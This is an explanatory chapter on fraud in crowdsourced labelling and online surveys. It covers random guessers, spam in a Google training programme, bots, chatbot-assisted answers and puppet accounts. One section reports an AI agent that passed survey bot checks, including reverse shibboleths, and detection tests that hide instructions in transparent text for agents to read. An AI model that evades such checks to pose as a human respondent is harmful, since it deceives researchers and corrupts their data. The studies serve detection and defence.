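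In tests on simulated workers, with cutoffs that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones, the method missed fewer than 1 percent of workers who gave long runs of one answer and about 5 percent of those who alternated, but 82 percent of random guessers. When the tasks come in random order and the two answers are equally common, an honest worker's answers also look like coin flips. Even with 2,000 tasks per worker, the method missed 44 percent of random guessers. A set of check questions has roughly the opposite strengths and stops most random guessers.

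A second method refits a statistical model without each worker in turn and flags anyone whose removal changes the fit significantly. This method also uses the other workers' answers. In a simulation of 120 workers, it caught all 12 spammers, including the four who guessed at random, but it is slow on large datasets.

Ba and colleagues then tried both methods on real people deciding whether two photographs showed the same face. They recruited 160 workers on Mechanical Turk, 138 on Prolific, and 152 US airport security officers who took part without pay. The order-based method flagged 29 people on Mechanical Turk, 10 on Prolific and 13 officers. Of the 29 on Mechanical Turk, 22 were less accurate than average, but only four of the 13 officers were. The researchers doubt that the officers were spamming, so some of these flags were probably false alarms. The second method flagged only 11 people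 across the three groups, all of them less accurate than average.

Common measures of agreement can miss the problem. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.44 on Mechanical Turk and 0.43 for the officers, so the two datasets looked equally good. Ba and colleagues' index, the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between workers, was 17 percent on Mechanical Turk and 8 percent for the officers, but it mainly detects workers who favour one answer.

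On Prolific, removing suspected spammers also lowered the p-value for one experimental condition from 0.09 to 0.02, below the usual threshold for significance. Their answers may have been hiding a real effect. The change is also a good reason to set exclusion rules before looking at results, since a researcher who can choose whom to remove can often produce a significant result.

### Making fake answers as much work as real ones

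Requesters can also change the task so that fewer people fake it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (2008), Kittur, Chi and Suh paid workers 5 cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale and suggest improvements in a text box. They used 14 articles that experienced Wikipedia administrators had already rated.

In the first version, 58 workers gave 210 ratings, each with a comment. Of the comments, 102 (48.6 percent) were useless. Filler included "None" and the same suggestion for more pictures pasted under every article. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute, which was probably too little time to read the article. The researchers flagged 123 ratings that showed at least one of these signs. Just eight workers had supplied 90 of them, so a few people working fast can make a crowd look much worse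 than it is.

In the second version, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords summarising it before they rated it. By then they had looked at most of what they needed for an honest rating. The 124 workers gave 277 ratings. Only seven responses (2.5 percent) had meaningless, wrong or pasted summaries, and the median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation between the workers' ratings and the administrators' rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

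In terms of the incentive condition, the redesign made faking a believable answer take about as much effort as answering honestly. Cheating then saves little or no effort, even if the requester catches few people. Workers can also tell from the questions that somebody might check their answers.

The fall from 48.6 to 2.5 percent probably overstates the effect, because the first figure counts useless suggestions and the second counts bad summaries. The researchers also ran the versions one after the other and had rejected the invalid work in the first, so the eight heavy offenders may have stayed away from the second. With only 14 articles, the rise in correlation could easily be chance. The rise in working time is harder to dismiss, but it meant lower hourly pay. At 5 cents a rating, the median time implies about $2.00 an hour in the first version and 73 cents in the second.

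Some tasks also attract more cheats than others. In 2010 and 2011, Eickhoff and de Vries compared two jobs on CrowdFlower. One paid 2 cents for judging whether a web page was relevant to a query. The other paid 5 cents for judging whether a page suited children of different ages and answering a short survey. They counted a worker as a cheat on a set of ten judgements if the worker missed the language question or disagreed with the majority at least half the time. They found 37.3 percent were cheats on the relevance task and 2.2 percent on the suitability task.

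They suggest that people in a hurry prefer simple, familiar tasks, while people looking for entertainment prefer new ones. That is plausible, but they didn't measure motives, and the two jobs differed in pay as well as in difficulty and novelty. The 37.3 percent may be too low, because a worker who marked every page irrelevant and got the language question right would usually agree with the majority and so would not count as a cheat.

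The comparisons within the relevance task are more informative because the work stayed the same. With check questions in place, the share of cheats was 28.4 percent when workers judged one page against ten queries, 21.9 percent when they judged ten pages against one query, and 18.5 percent when every pair was different. Repetition makes it easy to reuse an answer. Larger batches also attracted more cheats, with a significant increase from ten tasks upwards. This fits the earlier calculation that a given account deters cheating less as the batch grows.

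Raising workers' required approval rate from 95 to 99 percent reduced the share of cheats only from 28.4 to 26.2 percent. Admitting only US workers cut the share to 8.4 percent, but it excluded every honest worker elsewhere and lengthened the job from about three hours to 140.

Fast completion is a useful warning sign, though it mostly catches careless cheats. In the CrowdFlower survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, workers who typed gibberish finished fastest, while those who disguised their filler took longer. An early bad answer was another warning sign. More than 95 percent of the workers whose second open-ended answer was their first bad one gave at least one more bad answer later.

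### Spam in a Google training programme

Expert work can be hard to check because it relies heavily on free text, which the requester often lacks the expertise to judge. This makes it vulnerable to faking, even though it is supposed to be harder to fake than simple image labelling. Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, ran into this problem while working for Google. Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarises Sam Blum's June 2025 report for Inc. magazine, which cited internal Scale AI documents describing unqualified contractors who submitted shoddy work for training Google's Gemini models.

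Scale AI was supposed to staff a programme called "Bulba Experts" with authorities in the relevant fields. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into…*, Landymore's detailed and openly hostile account of Inc.'s findings, reports that contributors flooded the programme with what the documents called spam over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. This included "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The contributors were independent contractors working through Scale AI's platforms Remotasks and Outlier.

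Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them all. A former queue manager, whose job was to review contributors' work, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled that another team assigned 800 spammers to the project at once, and they spammed all of the tasks. Some of the people Scale AI caught came back using a VPN, which hides where a computer is connecting from.

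By this account, almost every term in the incentive condition favoured cheating. *D* was low because reviewers caught few cheats, and *V* was low because an account was worth little to anyone who could return after a ban. Faking the work also saved a lot of effort, since doing it honestly took expertise.

Scale AI's countermeasures were crude. In memos and guidelines, the company told staff to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT. Country bans remove honest workers along with spammers, and the VPN users had already found ways around them.

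Scale AI disputed the story. A spokesperson told Inc. that it contained "so many inaccuracies, it's hard to keep track" and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before data reached customers. In this reply, the spokesperson didn't deny that people submitted spam. Neither the company's statement nor Inc.'s findings, as Landymore relays them, includes an estimate of how much spam got past the checks. The figure of 800 spammers is one person's recollection. Landymore speculates that leftover gibberish might explain some of Google's poor AI-written search summaries, but offers no evidence.

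Explanations for the spam also differ. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* attributes it to a business built on cheap labour and to mass hiring without proper vetting, but a former contributor told Inc. that "people made so much money". Both can be true if the pay was poor for someone who did the work properly but good for someone who pasted in text.

The enforcement seems to have penalised some honest workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document Practices* reports that Business Insider found Scale AI spreadsheets open to anyone with the link. They listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "cheating", and some of the files named people the company had "mistakenly banned". The files may not concern the Google programme, but they suggest that *f*, the rate of wrongful flags, was above zero.

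Closer monitoring also burdens honest workers. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over Outlier's tracking and identity checks, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. As of November 3, no regulator had found wrongdoing.

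## Bots and language models that answer for pay

A person who clicks at random still has to sit there and click. A bot is a program that submits answers with no person judging each one, so its owner saves that time too and can run it on many accounts at once. Requesters tend to say "bot" whenever answers look automated, but the word covers several different things:

- A script fills in forms by fixed rules, for example by always choosing the first option and typing the same phrase in every text box. It has no grasp of the question.
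- A game-playing program labels pictures, or posts and likes messages, in a scheme that pays points or tokens.
- An AI agent is a language model that controls a web browser. It reads each page of a survey, answers it and moves on, so it can handle questions its owner has never seen.
- A person with a chatbot pastes a task into ChatGPT or a similar service and pastes the reply into the form. This isn't strictly a bot, because somebody is there throughout and may answer some of the questions unaided.

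### What automation does to the costs

Suppose each task pays *w*, and on each task there is a probability *h* that the requester catches the bot. The requester then closes the account and refuses to pay for that task, but the earlier payments stand. On average the account earns money for (1 − *h*)/*h* tasks before it closes. If each answer costs *b* to produce and a new account costs *R*, the bot makes a profit when

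*h* < (*w* − *b*)/(*w* + *R*).

If a task pays 5 cents, a new account costs $2 and running the bot costs almost nothing, the bot is profitable as long as the requester catches it less than once in 41 tasks. If a new account costs $20, the threshold is once in 401 tasks.

A bot's earnings don't depend on how many hours its owner works. The program only has to be written once, and if that takes $100 worth of effort, the cost spread over 100,000 answers is a tenth of a cent each. A person clicking at random, at 4 seconds per picture, can do 900 an hour before getting tired, whereas a bot's volume depends only on how many accounts its owner can get and how long they keep passing the checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work.

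A simple script costs almost nothing to run, but its answers are poor, so *h* is high. A language model gives better answers, which lowers *h*, but each answer costs more. If *b* is larger than *w*, the bot's operator loses money even when nobody checks the answers.

### The Mechanical Turk bot scare of 2018

In the summer of 2018, researchers using Mechanical Turk noticed a spike in bad survey answers, many from identical map coordinates, and rumours spread that bots were responsible. *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman's investigation for the recruiting company CloudResearch, traced the suspicious answers to about 60 locations tied to server farms, which are buildings full of computers that people elsewhere can use to hide where they are.

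Moss and Litman then invited 560 workers who had sent more than 80 percent of their tasks through server farms to take a survey. They got over 140 responses and compared them with 100 from ordinary workers. To detect programs, the survey included a captcha, which is a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for scripts, and a second answer form that people couldn't see but a script would fill in. Nobody in either group failed either test.

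Answers to other questions suggested that many of the server-farm workers were in India. When shown a picture of an eggplant, 95 percent of the ordinary workers called it that, while 89 percent of the server-farm workers called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English. Most of the server-farm workers failed a short English test that 96 percent of the others passed. They also took nearly twice as long over the survey, which would be unusual for a program built to earn money quickly. Their data were still bad, and more than half answered a personality questionnaire as inconsistently as if they had answered at random.

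Moss and Litman concluded that these were people outside the United States, probably in India, hiding their location to get work restricted to Americans. The study has some weaknesses. The sample could have missed real bots, because an unattended script might never respond to an email invitation. CloudResearch also sells a tool that blocks server farms. But the language evidence is hard to explain any other way. Litman later found social networks where people trade advice on getting into surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

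Requesters need to know whether bad answers come from people or programs, because a captcha doesn't stop a person who can barely read the questions, and a program that can read them may pass an English test.

Scripts did exist on Mechanical Turk, at least later. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific. The study flagged about 16 percent of 400 Mechanical Turk responses as probably not human. Those responses showed low consistency and comprehension, while three AI chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did far better. Gordon therefore thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

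### Programs that post and label for tokens

X, formerly Twitter, pays some users according to how much engagement their posts get. In May 2025 it sued eight men in Hanoi for allegedly gaming these payments. The Independent's *X’s ‘Creator Revenue Sharing Program’ gets ‘totally pwned’ by Vietnamese click farm* reports X's allegation that they used software to post computer-generated content from accounts opened with stolen identities, and to make those accounts like and repost one another. The complaint describes more than 1,700 transfers of the proceeds to banks in Vietnam. X also accuses the men of taking money from deserving creators, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Sues Vietnamese Men in RICO Suit Over Bot Manipulation* (2025).

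The Independent cites an estimate that the programme pays about $8 per million views. At that rate, someone opening one post a second by hand would generate about 3 cents an hour, so the alleged scheme only makes sense with software.

Other companies paid people to post on X. In "InfoFi" projects, most of them linked to cryptocurrencies, users earned tokens for promoting a project, according to Social Media Today. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) reports that X cut these apps' access to its systems on January 15, 2026. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed them for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" and expected the site to improve "once the bots realize they’re not getting paid anymore". Bier was treating the spam as a cobra effect, caused by the reward itself. Removing the reward is a sensible remedy for that, although his statement includes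 no count of the bots.

Data labelling has token schemes too. In July 2025 Sahara AI, a blockchain company, opened its labelling platform to anyone in the world and began paying in cryptocurrency (*Data Services Platform is Now Open to Everyone, with Real Crypto Rewards*, 2025). Its defences include reserving harder tasks for workers with a good record and banning inaccurate workers early. Sahara AI's *Announcing Season 2 of Data Services Platform* (2025) gives the example of a task that requires 80 percent accuracy, where a worker who makes two errors in the first five items is removed immediately.

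That rule works well against simple scripts: a script that picks at random between two options gets banned 81 percent of the time. But an honest worker who is right 85 percent of the time gets banned 16 percent of the time, while a language model that is right 95 percent of the time gets banned only 2 percent of the time. Any filter based only on accuracy will favour a bot once the bot is more accurate than the people.

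### Early estimates, and an agent that passed the checks

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific text. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine writing, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. The figure is still widely cited, but it describes a single task, which chatbots do very well. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people on Prolific directly whether they had used language models, and 34 percent said they had done so for open-ended questions.

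Both studies were about people using chatbots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself. It got past instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that most people can't answer but a language model can, meant to expose the model when it answers well. The abstract, quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), gives a success rate of 99.8 percent.

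Survey companies and academics pushed back, including Verasight in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that Westwood's agent completed a survey after a person had given it the link. To earn money on a platform such as Prolific, an agent would also have to get an account, keep up a believable identity over many studies and avoid device checks. They also object that Westwood didn't release the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. The journal that published Westwood rejected their reply. One coauthor of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

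Their main point is right. Westwood showed that the chance of catching an agent within a single survey can be close to zero, but did not show that accounts are cheap or that they last.

### Cheap agents get caught, so far

Gordon's study, which Prolific funded, checked about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies for AI agents. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent, with Mechanical Turk as the exception. In a trial run, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and won't let outsiders test the tool.

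A more independent test came in October 2026 with *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to AI agents, people on seven platforms and 211 people in person. The in-person group matters because some of the tests caught many humans. The researchers kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. These included checks of typing patterns and instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person doesn't see.

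Only 2.4 percent of the in-person group failed any of the five tests. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, and was 19.6 percent on the Qualtrics panel. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4 percent of people, about 4 percent of the Prolific sample and 40 percent of the Mechanical Turk sample were agents. The true shares may well be lower, because people who paste in text can also fail.

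The tests caught every commercial agent that worked alone, and all six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the survey. They caught fewer of the agents that had human help, as few as 67 percent for one product. They never caught the last agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. That agent cost $6.23 to run per survey, while the survey paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for people.

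The running cost of the agent that always escaped detection in this experiment would have to fall by 84 percent for it to break even, although *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* calls AI agents "inexpensive, untiring, and easily scaled". That is reassuring for now, but such costs can fall quickly. Low survey pay also makes it harder for agents to profit. The 3,242 Prolific participants in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), for example, got £0.75 each.

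Video may be another obstacle for bots. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17 percent of 240 agent runs. A 17 percent pass rate might still be enough for a bot owner with many accounts.

### How often people use chatbots

The best evidence on people who answer with chatbots comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They got 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories, and matched these with the workers' records on the platform. This let them see what workers had asked ChatGPT during a study, instead of guessing from the finished text. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

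ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of the submissions, or 1 percent, with no sign of an increase over time. About 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate drops to 0.4 percent.

The 1 percent figure could be too low. Most of these workers also used other AI services, which the researchers couldn't see, and people who cheat heavily may not want to share their chat histories. But the sample also left out everyone who rarely uses ChatGPT, which pushes the figure up.

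Estimates from other studies are much higher, partly because they count different things. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected anyone who admitted to using a language model, who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every open question.

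| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) | Workers using a model to summarise text | 33–46% on Mechanical Turk |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | People who said they had used one for open questions | 34% on Prolific |
| Xu and Malkin | People suspected from pasting or their own admission | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| Gordon's study | Responses flagged as written by a machine | Under 1% at 12 companies, about 16% on Mechanical Turk |
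| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | People failing at least one of five tests | 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with visible help from ChatGPT | 1% on Prolific |

Mechanical Turk did far worse than Prolific in every study that measured both. Xu and Malkin also found that 41 percent of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some of them may have been working together or been the same person.

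Surveys of AI use are unreliable in both directions. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed another 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 percent said they had ever used AI on a study. When workers reported only how many statements in a list were true, so that no one had to admit to using AI, the estimate was 14 percent. Of those surveyed, 63 percent used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the observed workers, at least 43 percent should have said they had used AI on a study. Some may have forgotten, since the observed workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each.

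Fear of losing money can't explain why assistance is so rare. Requesters paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the rest. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions visibly banned AI. In the earlier notation, *D* − *f* was about 0.001, so assistance barely raised the risk of rejection. Many people evidently do honest work anyway. A chatbot may also save little time on a short survey. In Xu and Malkin's study, the suspected users took a median of 10 minutes and the others about 6, although the difference could be due to chance.

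### Signs that researchers rely on

In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey of 155 researchers, 44 of the 100 with relevant experience had seen answers in their own data that they believed came from language models. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported this more often (60 percent), which suggests that some of the others had missed it.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on style and speed. Twenty-eight mentioned writing that sounded like AI, and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Nineteen noticed overly fluent or generic answers, 14 noticed similar answers from several workers, and 14 noticed leftover formatting marks. In nine cases, workers had volunteered the information. Only five researchers used automated detectors.

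Twenty-five of them removed the answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without one. Seventeen rejected the submissions and 17 blocked the workers, while 13 took no action against workers. This is much harsher than the near-universal approval that Sehgal and colleagues observed, which presumably occurred because most requesters never notice such answers.

A fast answer is a doubtful sign of language model use if Xu and Malkin are right that suspected users are, if anything, slower. Pasting is a better sign, but a single instance is weak evidence. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, and people copy text for many reasons, such as to look up a word.

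Simple questions helped distinguish suspected users from other participants in Xu and Malkin's study. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67 percent of suspected users answered correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others, even though the major chatbots answer it correctly. Xu and Malkin think that some people use a chatbot for the writing and then click through the rest without reading. If so, ordinary check questions still catch some of them.

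Prevention is harder to judge. When the researchers asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, too small a change to prove that the request worked. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste but estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants may still have used a language model. They also found that 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, a problem that blocking language models doesn't solve.

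### Contractors dismissed from OpenAI projects

AI companies face the same problem with their own contractors. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media in September, Cox (2026) spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects through outside firms. Their colleagues rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses, and some projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said it happened "all the time", but nobody gave a count.

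An internal document tells the reviewers who check other contractors' work not to use AI detection tools, because "They are not reliable." Reviewers look instead for signs such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell the contractor why they are suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Reviewers themselves may not use AI, even for translation or grammar.

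Banning detectors is reasonable if they are as unreliable as the document claims. But their replacement is one person's impression of another's writing, and the accused contractor isn't told what the evidence was. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters who read the answers suspected six people whom the pasting records and self-reports didn't implicate, and did not suspect 11 whom those sources did implicate. Contractors who naturally write in a polished, regular style risk being wrongly accused.

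One dismissed contractor admitted to Cox that the accusation was true, saying "I just needed a little boost and turned to AI to help me". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement". It also said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

### When the machine's answer is better

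Suppose a worker labels birds correctly 85 percent of the time and a language model does so 95 percent of the time. If the worker pastes each picture into the model and submits its answer, the requester gets better labels than the worker would have produced alone, so it seems odd to call this gaming.

If the requester wants only one correct name per picture, using a model isn't gaming, just as translating the instructions wasn't. The requester may be overpaying, since it could have run the model itself for less, but the worker hasn't tricked it. If the instructions ban AI, the worker is breaking the rules, but still isn't gaming in this sense if the requester wants only a correct name.

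When a requester buys several labels for each picture, workers can make the dataset worse by pasting in answers from a model that is more accurate than they are. Five honest workers who are each right 85 percent of the time, with independent errors, give a majority vote that is right 97 percent of the time. If all five paste in answers from the same model, which is right 95 percent of the time, the vote is also right only 95 percent of the time because their errors are no longer independent. The requester was paying for that independence as well as for accuracy. A worker who knows this and pastes anyway is gaming. Most workers don't know how many other people see the same picture, so it is up to the requester to tell them.

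When a requester asks which of two chatbot answers a person likes better, the correct response depends on the person, and a model can't work it out from the answers alone. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, accept that a model's labels are sometimes more accurate than people's, but argue that this doesn't help where human judgement is the standard, as in rating preferences or deciding what counts as toxic. They propose a scoring rule, discussed later with other payment rules, that gives credit only for information beyond what a model would supply.

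Some factual questions are meant to measure the person answering. A psychologist who asks people to recall a list of words is testing their memory, so a perfect answer from a chatbot ruins the measurement. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 55 percent used ChatGPT for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or a preference, 52 percent used it for knowledge or reasoning, and some did both. Either use can defeat the purpose of a research study, even when the answer is good.

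The hardest case is a worker who isn't fluent in English, writes an honest opinion and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar. The judgement is real, but the requester can't distinguish the result from an opinion the chatbot made up. Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when they would accept AI use, 22 named this kind of editing and 14 said never. Some of those 14 argued that if a model's output were good enough, nobody would need to hire workers, but that argument applies only when the model supplies the opinion itself. Requesters who want to allow editing can ask workers to disclose what they used and submit their original draft, provided that workers don't lose pay for answering honestly.

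## One person behind many accounts

A person with 50 accounts can answer the same survey 50 times without any software, and the requester then pays 50 times for one person's opinion. Multiple worker accounts controlled by the same person are called puppet accounts. They get around rules that let each worker take part only once, and they let the person keep earning after a ban. They differ from bots in that a human may have typed every answer, so captchas and simple attention checks don't stop them.

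Computer scientists call the general problem a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes it in computer networks that give the same job to several machines in case one is faulty or hostile. If one machine poses as several, the network can choose it every time, and the extra copies then give no protection. A requester who buys three labels for a picture relies on the same kind of redundancy.

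Two strangers can directly prove that they are different people only by doing something that one person couldn't do alone. A labelling job might ask every worker to answer new questions in the same minute, which someone with 50 accounts could not manage. Douceur proves that such tests work only if everyone takes them at the same time. Otherwise one participant can pass them repeatedly under new names, as people with puppet accounts do with attention checks. Recommendations also fail, because if any three members can vouch for a newcomer, someone who already has three accounts can add as many more as they like.

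Douceur concludes that large systems need a trusted authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different participant. In crowdsourcing, the platform can do this, because workers register there. But Wang and colleagues note that platforms earn fees on completed tasks, so they may have little financial reason to remove puppet accounts.

### Two studies that found puppets by accident

The most detailed evidence comes from two Mechanical Turk studies that Wang and colleagues ran in 2022 to test login methods. Both admitted only US workers with at least 500 finished tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. The researchers weren't looking for people with multiple accounts in either study.

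In the first, 558 accounts each created a password and filled in a questionnaire for 85 cents. Many of the passwords were identical, including some very unusual ones. The researchers looked up how common each repeated password was in a collection of about 5.6 billion leaked passwords, and used this to calculate the probability that so many people would choose it independently. The calculation is the same kind that gives the pass rate on check questions. One password appeared in 57 accounts but only about 22 times in the whole collection, so the probability of a coincidence is practically zero.

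By this test, about a third of the accounts were puppets. They belonged to 31 controllers who each had 2 to 57 accounts, and the three largest controllers held almost half of the puppets. At 85 cents per account, the largest controller would have earned $48.45 for answering one questionnaire 57 times.

The second study, with about 700 accounts, tested ways of memorising a four-digit PIN. The website gave each worker a random PIN and stored it in the browser so that a crash wouldn't change it. If someone came back in the same browser under another account and was assigned to the same one of four experimental groups, they got the same PIN. The researchers classed accounts with matching PINs as puppets, about 55 percent of the total. They report at least 38 controllers with two to eight accounts each, but that many puppets would require at least 48 controllers of that size.

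Luck explains few of the matching PINs. A group of 181 accounts contains 16,290 pairs, and there are 10,000 possible PINs, so one or two pairs should match by chance. Across all four groups, about six pairs should match by chance, which would account for 12 of the more than 380 accounts with matching PINs. The paper gives a much smaller probability, 0.00016, but that is the chance that one particular PIN repeats.

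A shared browser does not prove that accounts belong to one person, since members of a household may use the same computer. Different people may also choose the same password. One group of 19 accounts shared a password that makes up about one in 800 leaked passwords. At that rate, fewer than one account in the study would be expected to use it, but people inventing a throwaway password for an 85-cent survey may pick obvious ones more often than usual. They may also borrow a word from the survey page, which would make a password common in the study but rare elsewhere.

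Other errors make the counts too low. Someone who chose a new password for each account escaped the first test. In the second, a person's two accounts had only a one in four chance of both landing in the same group, and switching browsers avoided a match. The true shares could therefore be well above or below the published ones. The researchers had no data from other platforms, so it is unclear how common puppets are elsewhere.

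Most of the controllers seem to have worked by hand. In the password study, the researchers looked for signs of a program, such as identical scrolling, identical multiple-choice answers or always choosing the first item offered. Only one controller, with three accounts, showed more than one of these signs. Few controllers came back for the second session, and those who did often got their passwords wrong, for instance by mixing up capital letters. A program would probably have stored the password. Some controllers may still have automated part of the work, such as the questionnaire.

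In the password study, the new system significantly improved none of the three measures of password quality until the researchers removed the puppets, after which it significantly improved all three. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the researchers identified puppets by their passwords and then measured the quality of the passwords that remained. The filter itself may have produced part of the improvement.

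### How often one person wins the vote

Suppose a requester buys three labels for each picture, software assigns workers at random from a large pool, and one person controls a share *s* of the accounts. That person supplies at least two of the three labels with probability

3*s*²(1 − *s*) + *s*³.

When each picture gets three labels, a person with 10 percent of the accounts has a majority on about 3 percent of the pictures, and a person with 33 percent has a majority on about 25 percent. Buying five labels per picture reduces the 3 percent to 0.9 percent, but the 25 percent only to 20 percent, so extra labels are a poor defence against someone who already controls much of the pool.

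The owner with the most accounts in the password study held about 10 percent of the 558. Puppets made up about a third of the accounts, but they were split among 31 owners. If a requester had drawn three labels per picture from all the accounts, one owner would have supplied at least two of the three on just under 4 percent of pictures, assuming the owners didn't coordinate.

In an open market the risk can be much higher, because workers choose their own tasks. Someone who labels a batch under one account and then again under another supplies two of the three labels on every picture, even with only two accounts in a pool of thousands. If pay depends on agreement, that person also earns the reward for matching, whether or not the answer is right. Random assignment therefore reduces this risk, although someone whose accounts do far more tasks than everyone else's still gets more than a fair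 share of the votes.

### Why cheap new accounts hurt newcomers

Banning a puppet account has little effect if its owner can easily replace it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem with many players who meet repeatedly at random and can change their names. A player with a bad reputation can always return as a newcomer, so no punishment can be worse than the treatment newcomers receive. If players treat newcomers well, cheats can escape punishment by changing their names. The alternative is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations.

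Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than one in which members distrust newcomers, though it would be nicer to trust newcomers and punish only cheats. The proof assumes many players, who each eventually leave and sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes matter because a community that banishes everyone who appears to have cheated will lose some honest members.

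In the earlier 100-task batch, an account had to be worth about $5 to deter cheats when the requester caught half of them. A platform could create roughly that cost by paying newcomers 1 cent instead of 5 for their first 125 pictures. Every honest newcomer would then lose $5, and anyone the platform banned by mistake would lose it again. Since each picture takes 4 cents' worth of effort, many honest people would probably quit. Someone clicking at random could get through the 125 pictures with much less effort, so the platform would have to check newcomers' work especially carefully.

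Wang and colleagues suggest a deposit instead. The platform would keep part of it if it consistently flagged a worker's answers as bad. This is cheaper for honest workers. If a platform wrongly kept a $5 deposit from 5 percent of them, they would lose an average of 25 cents each. But a deposit shuts out people who can't spare the money, and workers have to trust the platform to judge them fairly.

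### The trade in established accounts

Any penalty that relies on an account's good record gets weaker when people can buy an account that already has one. Wang and colleagues saw Mechanical Turk accounts for sale in Facebook groups, where people also offered them for rent. AlgorithmWatch found similar posts for accounts on newer platforms, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific.

The trade seems to be large. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, quoting a Business Insider investigation, reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. The main AI-training companies ban reselling accounts, but sellers advertised "verified" ones on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. Some of these offers may be scams, so the number of groups is a poor measure of how many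 working accounts are traded.

A ban can cost a buyer no more than the market price of another account, as with the $2 replacement accounts earlier. Dues don't remove this limit, because one person can pay them and sell the account to another.

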